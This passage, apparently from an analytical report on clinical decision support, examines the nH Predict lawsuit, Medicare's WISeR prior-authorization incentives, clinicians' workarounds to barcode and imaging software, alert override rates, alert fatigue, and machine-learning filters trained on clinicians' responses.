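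The lawsuit may never resolve the medical question. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, based on a promise in the plans' documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that any particular patient needed more days. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that members paid for a review of their claims that they did not get.

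The case has forced the company to disclose more about its incentives. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's design goals, the savings it expected from naviHealth, and the performance evaluations and pay of staff who make recommendations about care (*Order*, 2026). The company did not have to produce the source code. This seems the right priority for a dispute about objectives, because the code could show how the model reaches 17 days without showing what a manager expected a coordinator to do with that number.

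Neither side had won on the central question by September 2026, the date of the latest filings listed by Georgetown Law. In August no witness had given a deposition about the facts, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), and the parties had not argued over whether the case could proceed as a class action. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October 14.

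### Paying companies for refusals

The payment rule is public in WISeR, a trial that began in 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired technology companies to review requests for selected treatments in traditional Medicare. Until then, traditional Medicare had mostly paid for care without prior authorization (approval in advance). The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the companies use AI to reach an initial decision, and a licensed clinician must sign off before they refuse a request. Doctors who don't ask in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

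CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the companies receive a share of the savings from requests and claims they refuse. For a request refused in advance, CMS starts with the region's average Medicare spending on that treatment, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. A company therefore earns more for refusing an expensive treatment than for refusing a cheap one, and earns nothing for approving a treatment.

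EFF, a digital rights group, argues that this gives the companies a financial reason to deny care. It also objects that little is known about their AI systems and that human reviewers may defer to the software's recommendations.

CMS points to several safeguards. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria. They earn nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient gets reversed, and they must pay for handling every resubmission. CMS audits their decisions and can reduce their payments or remove them from the program.

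Whether these safeguards are strong enough depends on their size. In a made-up example, a company earns $400 for each refusal that stands. It correctly refuses 200 of 1,000 requests and earns $80,000. If it also refuses 100 requests that meet the criteria, and doctors get 20 of these decisions reversed, the other 80 earn it another $32,000, less perhaps $1,000 for processing the resubmissions. Withholding payment for reversed decisions doesn't remove this profit, because most of the wrong refusals go unchallenged. To remove it, the quality adjustment would have to cut all of the company's payments by about 28%.

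Early figures suggest that doctors in Texas often challenge refusals. PYMNTS reports that the companies approved about 62% of requests there on first submission and 84% after further review, which implies that more than half of the requests first refused were later approved. Some of those requests may only have lacked paperwork, so the figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes. But they do suggest that many patients waited longer for treatment that Medicare then agreed to cover.

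The trial may also save less than its design suggests. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, the health policy group KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, partly because the selected treatments make up a small share of Medicare's spending. Most of the spending on these treatments, and most of its growth, comes from skin substitutes, which are products for covering wounds. That growth is largely due to rising prices, which reviewers can't lower by refusing unnecessary treatments.

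### What better prediction leaves unsettled

Some of these disputes are partly about facts that a better model would help establish, such as whether a patient could manage at home. But people who agree on every prediction can still want different things. Suppose the insurer, the nursing facility and the patient all accept the forecast below, and each day in the facility costs the insurer $500.

| Day the patient goes home | Chance of returning to hospital within a month | Cost of the stay |
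|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12% | $7,000 |
| 18 | 8% | $9,000 |
| 22 | 7% | $11,000 |

The facility earns most if the patient stays until day 22. The insurer does best if the patient leaves on day 14, even if it pays $15,000 for each return to hospital, because keeping the patient until day 18 costs it $2,000 more and saves only $600 on average. The patient might choose day 18, or might accept the extra risk to go home four days sooner. A more accurate model would change the numbers in the table, but someone would still have to decide whose preference should take priority.

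The reply to this argument is that institutions can settle such conflicts by changing the rules, so they don't need a model to do it. If Medicare charged the insurer $60,000 for each return to hospital, a stay until day 18 would cost the insurer an extra $2,000 but save it an average of $2,400 in charges, making day 18 its cheapest choice. The forecast would not change. Someone would still have to set the charge, and so decide how much it is worth to keep a patient out of hospital. But a public agency can make that decision openly, and patients and insurers can argue about it.

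The three cases partly support this reply. The only claims by UnitedHealth's members that survived in court rested on the company's written promise about who makes decisions. A contract is much weaker protection when its signers share a hidden aim, as Practice Fusion and Purdue did. The doctors and patients affected by the alert were not parties to that contract, and it took a criminal law against kickbacks to punish the arrangement.

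Disclosure works best for people who can act on it. If a clinic learned that an opioid maker's marketing department had paid for its pain alert, it could switch the alert off or change software. A patient recovering from a broken leg can't easily change insurers halfway through a stay, and knowing that the insurer used nH Predict would mainly help the patient appeal.

Rules can therefore deal with many conflicts that come from secrecy or from paying someone for the wrong result, but they can't make every goal compatible. A hospital with one free nurse may have to choose between answering more sepsis alerts and spending longer with patients already in its care. Writing down the priority lets staff see and object to it, but one group of patients will still get less of the nurse's time.

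## How staff work around decision support

Nurses and doctors have to apply the priorities built into a hospital's software to real patients in limited time. When the software doesn't fit the situation, staff often use a workaround, which is a way to complete a task without following the software's procedure. Researchers often define workarounds as informal and temporary, as *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* does, but some become routine.

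Workarounds take three main forms. Staff may enter false or empty input so the software lets them continue, or avoid the step that triggers it. They may also do extra work to make a badly fitting tool usable, which researchers call repair work.

| Workaround | Example | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| False or empty input | A doctor ticks a symptom the patient doesn't have, to get a scan approved | An appropriate order |
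| Avoided step | A nurse gives a drug without scanning its barcode | An override, or a drug recorded later |
| Repair work | A nurse studies a patient's chart before phoning a doctor about a risk score | A phone call, or nothing |

False input is the hardest workaround to find in the records because it looks like compliance. A manager who checks only how often staff follow the procedure could conclude that a tool is working well when staff are entering whatever it accepts.

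### Barcode checks at the bedside

Barcode systems are supposed to catch drug errors just before they reach the patient. A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if something doesn't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied how staff at five US hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006.

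People don't readily report when they deviate from safety rules, so the researchers combined several methods. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings. They also took part in one hospital's effort to list every way the process could fail, and analyzed a month of computer records from four hospitals.

Researchers found 15 types of workaround that staff used with barcode scanning when giving drugs. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. Another seven change a step or add an unauthorized one, and the last is recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply closets and computer carts, or wore them on their belts. The software accepted these copies, so nurses could scan one without checking who was in the bed. Others scanned one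 package twice when a dose needed two tablets, although the second package might have held a different strength.

The researchers traced these practices to 31 probable causes.

| Source of the problem | Causes found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery is dead |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods |
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends a different tablet size from the one ordered |
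| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep or too agitated to scan |
| Surroundings | 3 | The room has no wireless connection |

Some computer carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the hallway and couldn't see a warning that they were about to treat the wrong patient. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

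During the month the records cover, nurses went ahead without a confirming scan for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient checks. For about three quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the scan had failed. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 60% of the patient overrides, and equipment failures such as dead batteries accounted for another 22%.

These percentages are a poor measure of how common workarounds are. Overriding the system may be the best option available when a wristband is torn, and some workarounds, such as scanning a copy on the doorjamb, leave a normal record. Direct observation can produce much higher figures. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, researchers watched nurses at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 without revealing what they were looking for. The newsletter Patient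 Safety Solutions reports that 62.7% of the almost 6,000 drug administrations they saw involved at least one workaround. The Dutch and American figures measure different things in different hospitals, but the gap suggests that a hospital relying on override records would miss many workarounds.

The barcode systems still caught errors. In one later year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed their actions after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient. Koppel and colleagues therefore wanted hospitals to keep the systems and make it "easier to follow policy than work around it". Progress has been slow. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study of 44 nurses at a Norwegian hospital and calls problems with barcode systems "rampant".

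### Entering whatever gets the scan approved

Medicare tried using decision support to reduce unnecessary scans. In a two-year demonstration that began in October 2011, participating doctors had to consult software whenever they ordered one of 12 common CT, MRI or heart scans for a Medicare patient. The doctor chose a scan and entered the reasons for it, and the software rated the order as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate according to guidelines from medical societies. Medicare paid for the scan whatever the rating.

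The software could rate only 35.0% of the 139,757 imaging orders doctors placed in a Medicare demonstration, according to CMS's *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress*. For the other 65%, either no guideline covered the patient's situation or the doctor's entries didn't match one. The research organization RAND evaluated the demonstration, and its *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015) describes the same problem in an analysis of 117,348 orders. Doctors estimated that ordering a scan took them 7.2 minutes with the software, up from 3.9 minutes before.

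*Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) reports how doctors in focus groups said they got through the software's screens. One said colleagues had learned which box would get them the test and "just checked that box whether it was a truthful answer or not". Another usually clicked an option he or she called "the cop-out". A third went back over the patient's symptoms and diagnosis codes until the software rated the order appropriate, and didn't consider this gaming the system. That doctor may have been right, since the first code could have described the patient poorly. The software did not store doctors' own reasons for their orders, so the evaluators could not count the false entries.

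False entries can make a program look successful without changing anyone's care. Suppose the software rates 70 of 100 scan orders appropriate. If doctors then enter false reasons for 10 of the others, the share rated appropriate rises to 80%, but patients still get the same 100 scans.

The demonstration's results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Once doctors began to see the ratings, the share of rated orders judged appropriate rose in all but one of the participating groups of practices. The number of scans hardly changed. Timbie and colleagues compared the doctors with similar ones outside the demonstration and found no significant effect on the number of scans in five of seven groups, and about one fewer scan per 100 patients in the other two. The share of orders that went unrated also changed during the demonstration, which could have raised the appropriate share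 without any false entries.

Doctors had reasons for not taking the ratings seriously. The software rated a scan only after they had chosen it, and many would have preferred help with choosing. One group of practices estimated that 20% to 30% of the guidelines conflicted with its own standards of care. Only two of the 97 focus group participants described the guidelines as useful.

Congress made this kind of software mandatory before CMS reported these results to it. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act, enacted on April 1, 2014, required doctors to consult approved software before ordering advanced imaging for Medicare patients, starting in 2017. Doctors whose ordering was far out of line with the criteria would eventually need prior authorization.

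The penalties never took effect. According to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a voluntary period began in July 2018, and a test period began in January 2020, during which Medicare did not refuse claims for lacking proof of a consultation. CMS extended the test period during the COVID-19 pandemic, then paused the program and withdrew its regulations, effective January 1, 2024. As of March 2026, it had set no date for restarting. The billing company APS's *2024 Update* (2024) says that CMS cited the difficulty of reporting consultations through insurance claims. The suspension was therefore not an official judgment of the software's advice or the honesty of doctors' answers.

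### Blocking the way round

A hospital that wants staff to stop ignoring an alert can turn it into a hard stop, which blocks an order until a condition is met. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a slightly weaker version in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011).

The alert concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some continued to prescribe the combination. In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, either to this usual practice or to a new alert that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering into the computer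 that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because it allowed exceptions only by a deliberately inconvenient route.

Clinicians could have selected the pneumonia option just to get past the alert, as others did with the boxes in the imaging software, but they used it for only seven alerts. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when clinicians in the other group would have seen an alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

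The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months, one month early, because four patients had missed or waited for drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding it from half the clinicians.

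These problems affected about one in thirteen of the 52 patients for whom the alert appeared. The trial's main measure could not detect them, because it counted a doctor giving up on an urgently needed antibiotic as a success if the doctor did not reorder it within 10 minutes. The researchers also did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a review, lists the alert as beneficial for prescribing but not for patients' outcomes.

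When clinicians can easily override an alert, someone who knows more about the patient than the rule's author did can still give the right treatment. If the system blocks the order instead, its designers have to anticipate every justified exception. In this trial, any clinician could phone the pharmacy in urgent cases, but treatment was still late for some patients, so providing an exception may not be enough if it is awkward to use.

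### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Elish and Watkins studied how Duke's hospital brought Sepsis Watch into use. In *Repairing Innovation*, they found that the nurse's phone call to the emergency physician, a single step in Duke's plan, took a great deal of effort.

The calls reversed the usual hierarchy. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the study, nurses now had to raise a possible diagnosis with physicians about patients the nurses had not seen. Hospital managers considered the emergency department the best place to catch sepsis, but some emergency physicians did not see the disease as a priority there and complained that the system interfered with their professional judgment.

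Physicians asked nurses why the model had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Nurses began reviewing the patient's chart before calling so they could offer clinical facts along with the score. They learned when physicians were likely to be receptive and avoided calling at the worst times of day. They sometimes waited to discuss several patients in one call to avoid repeated interruptions, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*. Nurses also gauged physicians' moods by asking how they were doing, according to Data & Society, which published the study. Research described by MIT found that physicians had felt overridden by the tool and that nurses worked to protect the physicians' autonomy.

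None of this was in the specification, which covered the data, the score and who should call whom. Such a list of steps has no obvious place for tact, and before launch the designers could hardly have known which physicians would object or why. Elish and Watkins argue that the omission also reflects how people in AI value inventing a system much more than the daily work of making it function, which nurses often do with little recognition. The calls were emotionally draining, and a hospital that planned its staffing from the specification would set aside no time to prepare for them.

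Repair work also makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed. Duke's managers believed that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls helped mainly by reminding physicians about sepsis. If so, regular calls without a model might have produced some of the benefit, and the model might help little in a hospital where nobody makes the calls well.

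Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, and the AUPRC between 0.177 and 0.252. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions hold up with other patients, but these figures don't depend on whether nurses made any phone calls in response to them.

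Repair work can also take time away from patients. Bailey and colleagues (2020) observed two English hospitals that introduced an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury, and found that coordinating around it could displace care. Better predictions may not solve this. Modi, who calls checking and documenting AI advice "verification work", cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion even though the alerts had become more accurate.

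### Bad design or unsafe shortcut

Koppel and colleagues see workarounds mainly as evidence of bad design. They found no malicious ones, and many began with a practical obstacle such as a dead battery. On this view, the specification did not match conditions on the ward, and telling nurses to follow it more strictly will not help. The title of a 2025 paper by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues captures how this can feel to staff. It begins "I know I shouldn't but …" and presents workarounds as something nurses use to do their job well.

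The opposing view is that safety steps exist because people make mistakes when they are busy and confident. Scanning a patient's barcode from a doorjamb defeats the identity check, however good the nurse's reasons. Some of the workarounds at the five hospitals had little to do with faulty equipment. For example, some nurses stopped reading drug labels because they trusted the scanner to catch any error.

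Both views can be right about the same workaround, because one is about its cause and the other is about its danger. A nurse may scan a copied barcode because the cart doesn't fit through the door, and scanning the copy may still lead to a patient getting someone else's drug.

A hospital has to watch people work to find the cause of a workaround, since its records may show a normal scan whatever the cause. An observer can note whether the required step was possible and how long it would have taken. The hospital can then remove the obstacle and observe again. If nurses stop using copied barcodes once the wristbands are readable and the carts fit, the design was the cause. If they continue, habit or poor training becomes more likely, though the staffing plan may also leave no time for scanning. At the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, changes to the software and to hospital policies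 reduced several workarounds, and targeted training helped staff use the equipment more efficiently.

To investigate false input, reviewers could compare the reasons doctors entered for a sample of scans with the patients' charts and judge whether each scan was justified. If most of the scans with false reasons were medically sound, the guidelines or the menus were too narrow. If most were unnecessary, doctors were evading good advice. To investigate repair work, the hospital could compare how often physicians act on calls from the experienced nurses and from their replacements when those nurses are away. If physicians act on far fewer of the replacements' calls, the tool depends partly on the caller's skill, and the hospital should train and staff for it.

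The more dangerous a workaround is, the faster a hospital should act. Replacing carts can take months, but the hospital can remove the spare barcodes from the doorjambs the same day, provided nurses have another safe way to identify their patients in the meantime.

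## Overriding advice and following wrong advice

Most alerts let clinicians continue without following the advice, which is called an override, so clinicians who disagree with an alert rarely need a workaround. Clinicians can also err by following wrong advice. Hospitals that expect clinicians to catch a tool's errors need them to reject bad advice and accept good advice, and a count of overrides doesn't show whether they do either.

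### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows this for outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column shows how often reviewers judged the override appropriate.

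| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers agreed with nearly all of the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. A manager who saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the two types of alert differently.

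The software's settings matter too. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% were warnings about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make one 9 mg dose of warfarin could trigger several. The software issued more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients.

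Researchers also define overrides differently. At an emergency department in Seoul, warnings appear as a line of text beside the order, and doctors don't have to respond. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used the department's computer log and found that doctors had overridden 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. Residents overrode 64.2% of their alerts and senior faculty 55.9%. Doctors overrode 68.6% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57.1% for the most severely ill.

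Researchers at the same department later checked its log against patients' records. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not. Often a doctor had removed the order after the warning and then placed the identical order again. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours, which brought the total to 355, or 92.9%, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The department's overall rate was probably lower, because the researchers sampled only from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. But a hospital that relied on its log would have badly overestimated how often doctors took the advice.

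### When an override is the right decision

Reviewers usually judge an override by comparing it with guidelines and the patient's record. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides involved drug pairs that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure may not apply to their colleagues.

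The researchers then checked whether clinicians had done what they said they would. Clinicians had chosen "will monitor as recommended" in 121 appropriate overrides, but they did the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). In 70 of the 80 cases where clinicians chose "other" and typed no explanation, the notes contained a possible reason. Clinicians carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If "appropriate" also required this follow-through, the share of overrides counted as appropriate would fall from 68.2% to 43%.

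The share in hospitals seems similar. In a US inpatient study that Alsaidan and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode about 73% of alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicates, and reviewers considered 60% of the overrides appropriate.

These percentages depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. Nanji also worked on the study by Slight and colleagues, which covered the same three years as the outpatient study in the table. Yet the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate was 68.2% in one and 12% in the other. In three intensive care studies included in the review by Poly and colleagues, that share was 0%, 82% and 84%. Differences between patients can hardly explain a gap that large.

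Some evidence suggests that the judgments reflect real danger. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, found 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. If 800 of 1,000 overrides were appropriate, about 22 cases would follow those overrides and 33 would follow the other 200. A fifth of the overrides would account for most of the cases, so reducing all overrides equally would be a poor use of effort. The study doesn't prove that accepting the alerts would have prevented the harm, since clinicians may make more doubtful decisions when patients are already very ill.

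Many alerts are correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany checked 647 alerts, most of which the software had graded severe. The content was correct in 535 (82.7%), but only 105 of those mattered for the patient. For example, taking candesartan with spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but an alert about this adds little if the patient's potassium is normal and staff are already measuring it.

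The Erlangen pharmacists raised the relevant alerts with doctors on ward rounds, along with other problems they had found themselves. Doctors accepted 92.2% of these 244 interventions. Nearly two thirds of the interventions concerned problems for which the software had not prompted the pharmacists, so the alerts were incomplete as well as too numerous. The high acceptance rate suggests that doctors were willing to take advice once someone had removed the irrelevant warnings, but they may also have accepted it because a colleague is harder to dismiss in person than an alert on a screen.

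In Seoul, Park and colleagues assessed both the alert and the doctor's response, which gives a fuller picture than an override rate.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Most of the overrides were justified, but doctors overrode more than half of the 28 relevant alerts and should have ignored 8 of the 21 alerts they followed. The numbers are small, and the three reviewers often disagreed before reaching a consensus, especially about the doctors' responses, but both kinds of error occurred in the same department with the same software.

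### Useful alerts that clinicians dismiss

A clinician may dismiss an alert and act on it later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, which they had tested in a randomized trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert recommended a specific drug or a higher dose and included an order ready to sign. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and postponed another 14.6%.

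The most common reason for an override was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", followed by plans to review the chart or discuss treatment with the patient. These three reasons account for 88% of the overrides. They make sense because the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, often before there had been any chance to examine the patient. One doctor asked the hospital to "ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". (A BPA, or best practice advisory, is what Epic calls such an alert.)

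The alert changed treatment, although its override rate would have made it a candidate for removal. Among patients whose doctors received it, 49.9% got a recommended order, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. Many doctors seem to have closed the alert, seen the patient and then written the order in the usual way.

Written reasons help only if clinicians have time to write them and expect someone to read them. Samal and colleagues found comments such as "white coat syndrome" (blood pressure that rises because the patient is nervous at the clinic) and "Not PCP", from a doctor who was not the patient's primary care physician. Using home readings could address the first problem, and sending the alert to someone else could address the second. In the Saudi hospitals, 68% of free-text reasons were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". But only about 0.3% of the overrides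 included free text. The larger loss of information came from the menu, where doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override", which explains nothing, for another 43.3%.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against assuming that an override always means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. Clinicians may also override a message because it was a duplicate, arrived at the wrong time or did not apply to a known exception.

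### Is alert fatigue real?

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. *Alert Fatigue*, from the US government's health care research agency (AHRQ), describes busy workers becoming desensitized to safety alerts and ignoring the critical ones along with the many trivial ones. If this is right, every unnecessary alert makes the necessary ones less effective, and a hospital could improve safety by removing warnings that are harmless on their own.

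Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two mechanisms that people often combine under the name "alert fatigue". One is cognitive overload, where clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, and the other is desensitization, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it. The remedy for overload is fewer alerts or less work, while the remedy for desensitization might be to retire an old alert or change how it looks.

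To test both ideas, the researchers analyzed 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

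Limited time could explain much of the 30% drop in acceptance, although the drop looks like a dose-response effect in which more alerts produce more fatigue. If a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit, the acceptance rate is 33% with three reminders and 25% with four, a fall of a quarter without any fatigue. The study also compared clinicians with one another and did not randomly assign them different numbers of alerts, so those who received more may have had other reasons to accept fewer.

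Other results from the study fit the fatigue explanation less well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Desensitization would predict that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders would decline over time, but it did not. The drug alerts provided little evidence either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

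The earlier evidence that Ancker and colleagues summarize is also mixed. In one study, the response rate to an alert for recruiting patients into a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In another, overrides became less common after a hospital switched off irrelevant alerts. But a systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

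More recently, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that clinicians were more likely to override an alert about painkillers with each additional one. But the alerts also fired for refills, so a doctor seeing the warning for the third time may already know that the patient tolerates the drug. That is a good reason to override it, unrelated to being tired of alerts.

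Doctors also seem to distinguish between alerts. In Seoul, they overrode 51.9% of allergy alerts and 65.3% of dose alerts, and they overrode a smaller share of alerts for sicker patients. If they were dismissing everything by reflex, these rates should be similar. The differences don't rule out fatigue, but they suggest that doctors still notice what many of the alerts are about.

Interviews suggest that staff do experience alert fatigue, though its extent is unclear. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff blamed alerts that were poorly timed, irrelevant or meant for someone in a different role. Some reported less fatigue from plainly useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Overall, the evidence supports cutting repeated and irrelevant alerts, which waste time in any case. There is much weaker evidence that clinicians will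 then start to heed the alerts that remain.

### Filters trained on what clinicians accept

One way to cut alerts is to predict which ones a clinician will accept and hide the rest. The computer log already records the response to every past alert, so no one has to label the training data by hand.

In *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicted whether clinicians would follow an alert, using 60,399 alerts from eight hospitals. Each alert flagged a laboratory test as a duplicate of an earlier one and advised cancelling it. The model predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.82. Clinicians complied less often when the previous result had been abnormal, which is a sensible reason to repeat a test, and when they were ordering outside a visit, for example after a phone call. Their personal habits also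 seemed to matter. The researchers estimated that using the model to filter alerts could have avoided more than 1,900 of them while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar filter that New York University's hospital system used on an alert recommending the shingles vaccine. Doctors' response rates to the alert had ranged from 0% to 92%, so the model used each doctor's history as well as information about the patient. Staff retrained it every day. In a six-week pilot, they switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks, and it hid 43.7% of the alerts. Doctors ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the filter and 331 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but six weeks is too short to exclude a small loss,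 and five fewer vaccines a week would come to 260 a year.

The target variable in these models is the clinician's response. It is a proxy for whether the alert is worth showing, as cost was for patients' need. For an alert with features x, the filter estimates:

P(accepted | x) = P(right | x) × P(accepted | right, x) + P(wrong | x) × P(accepted | wrong, x)

"Right" means that following the alert would benefit the patient. The hospital wants to raise the first product on the right-hand side and lower the second, because accepting a wrong alert does harm. The filter adds the two products, so an increase in either counts the same.

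Suppose two hospital alerts each appear 100 times, and clinicians respond to each without distinguishing when it is right from when it is wrong.

| | Kidney dose alert | Drug substitution alert |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the patient | 90 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 10% | 60% |
| Right and accepted | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong and accepted | 1 | 48 |
| Right and ignored | 81 | 8 |

A filter that hides alerts with less than a 30% chance of acceptance would remove the kidney alert and keep the substitution alert. The hospital's acceptance rate would rise from 35% to 60%, and staff would see half as many messages. But the 48 wrong changes would continue, and nine patients would lose a correction to their dose. The 81 patients whose doctors had ignored a good alert would be no worse off, but there would be no more overrides to show that something was wrong. The kidney alerts in Nanji's study are close to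 this case. Clinicians overrode 78% of them, and reviewers agreed with only 12% of those overrides.

Supporters of these filters can argue that an ignored alert doesn't help the patient, even if the alert is correct. When Chen and colleagues tested their model on past data, doctors had ignored 99.8% of the alerts it ranked in the bottom half. Hiding these alerts saves time and loses almost nothing. Clinicians' responses also reflect expert judgment, and the Seoul reviewers considered 92.4% of them appropriate. The argument is strong when the stakes are low, as with a duplicate blood test.

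Dismissals are a weaker guide to which alerts to hide when a dismissed alert still has an effect. In the trial of the kidney disease alert, recommended orders rose by 15 percentage points although doctors dismissed or postponed most of the messages. A model trained only on the response to each message would have learned to hide an alert that was working. The vaccine filter partly avoided this problem by also counting vaccine orders placed during the visit as a positive response.

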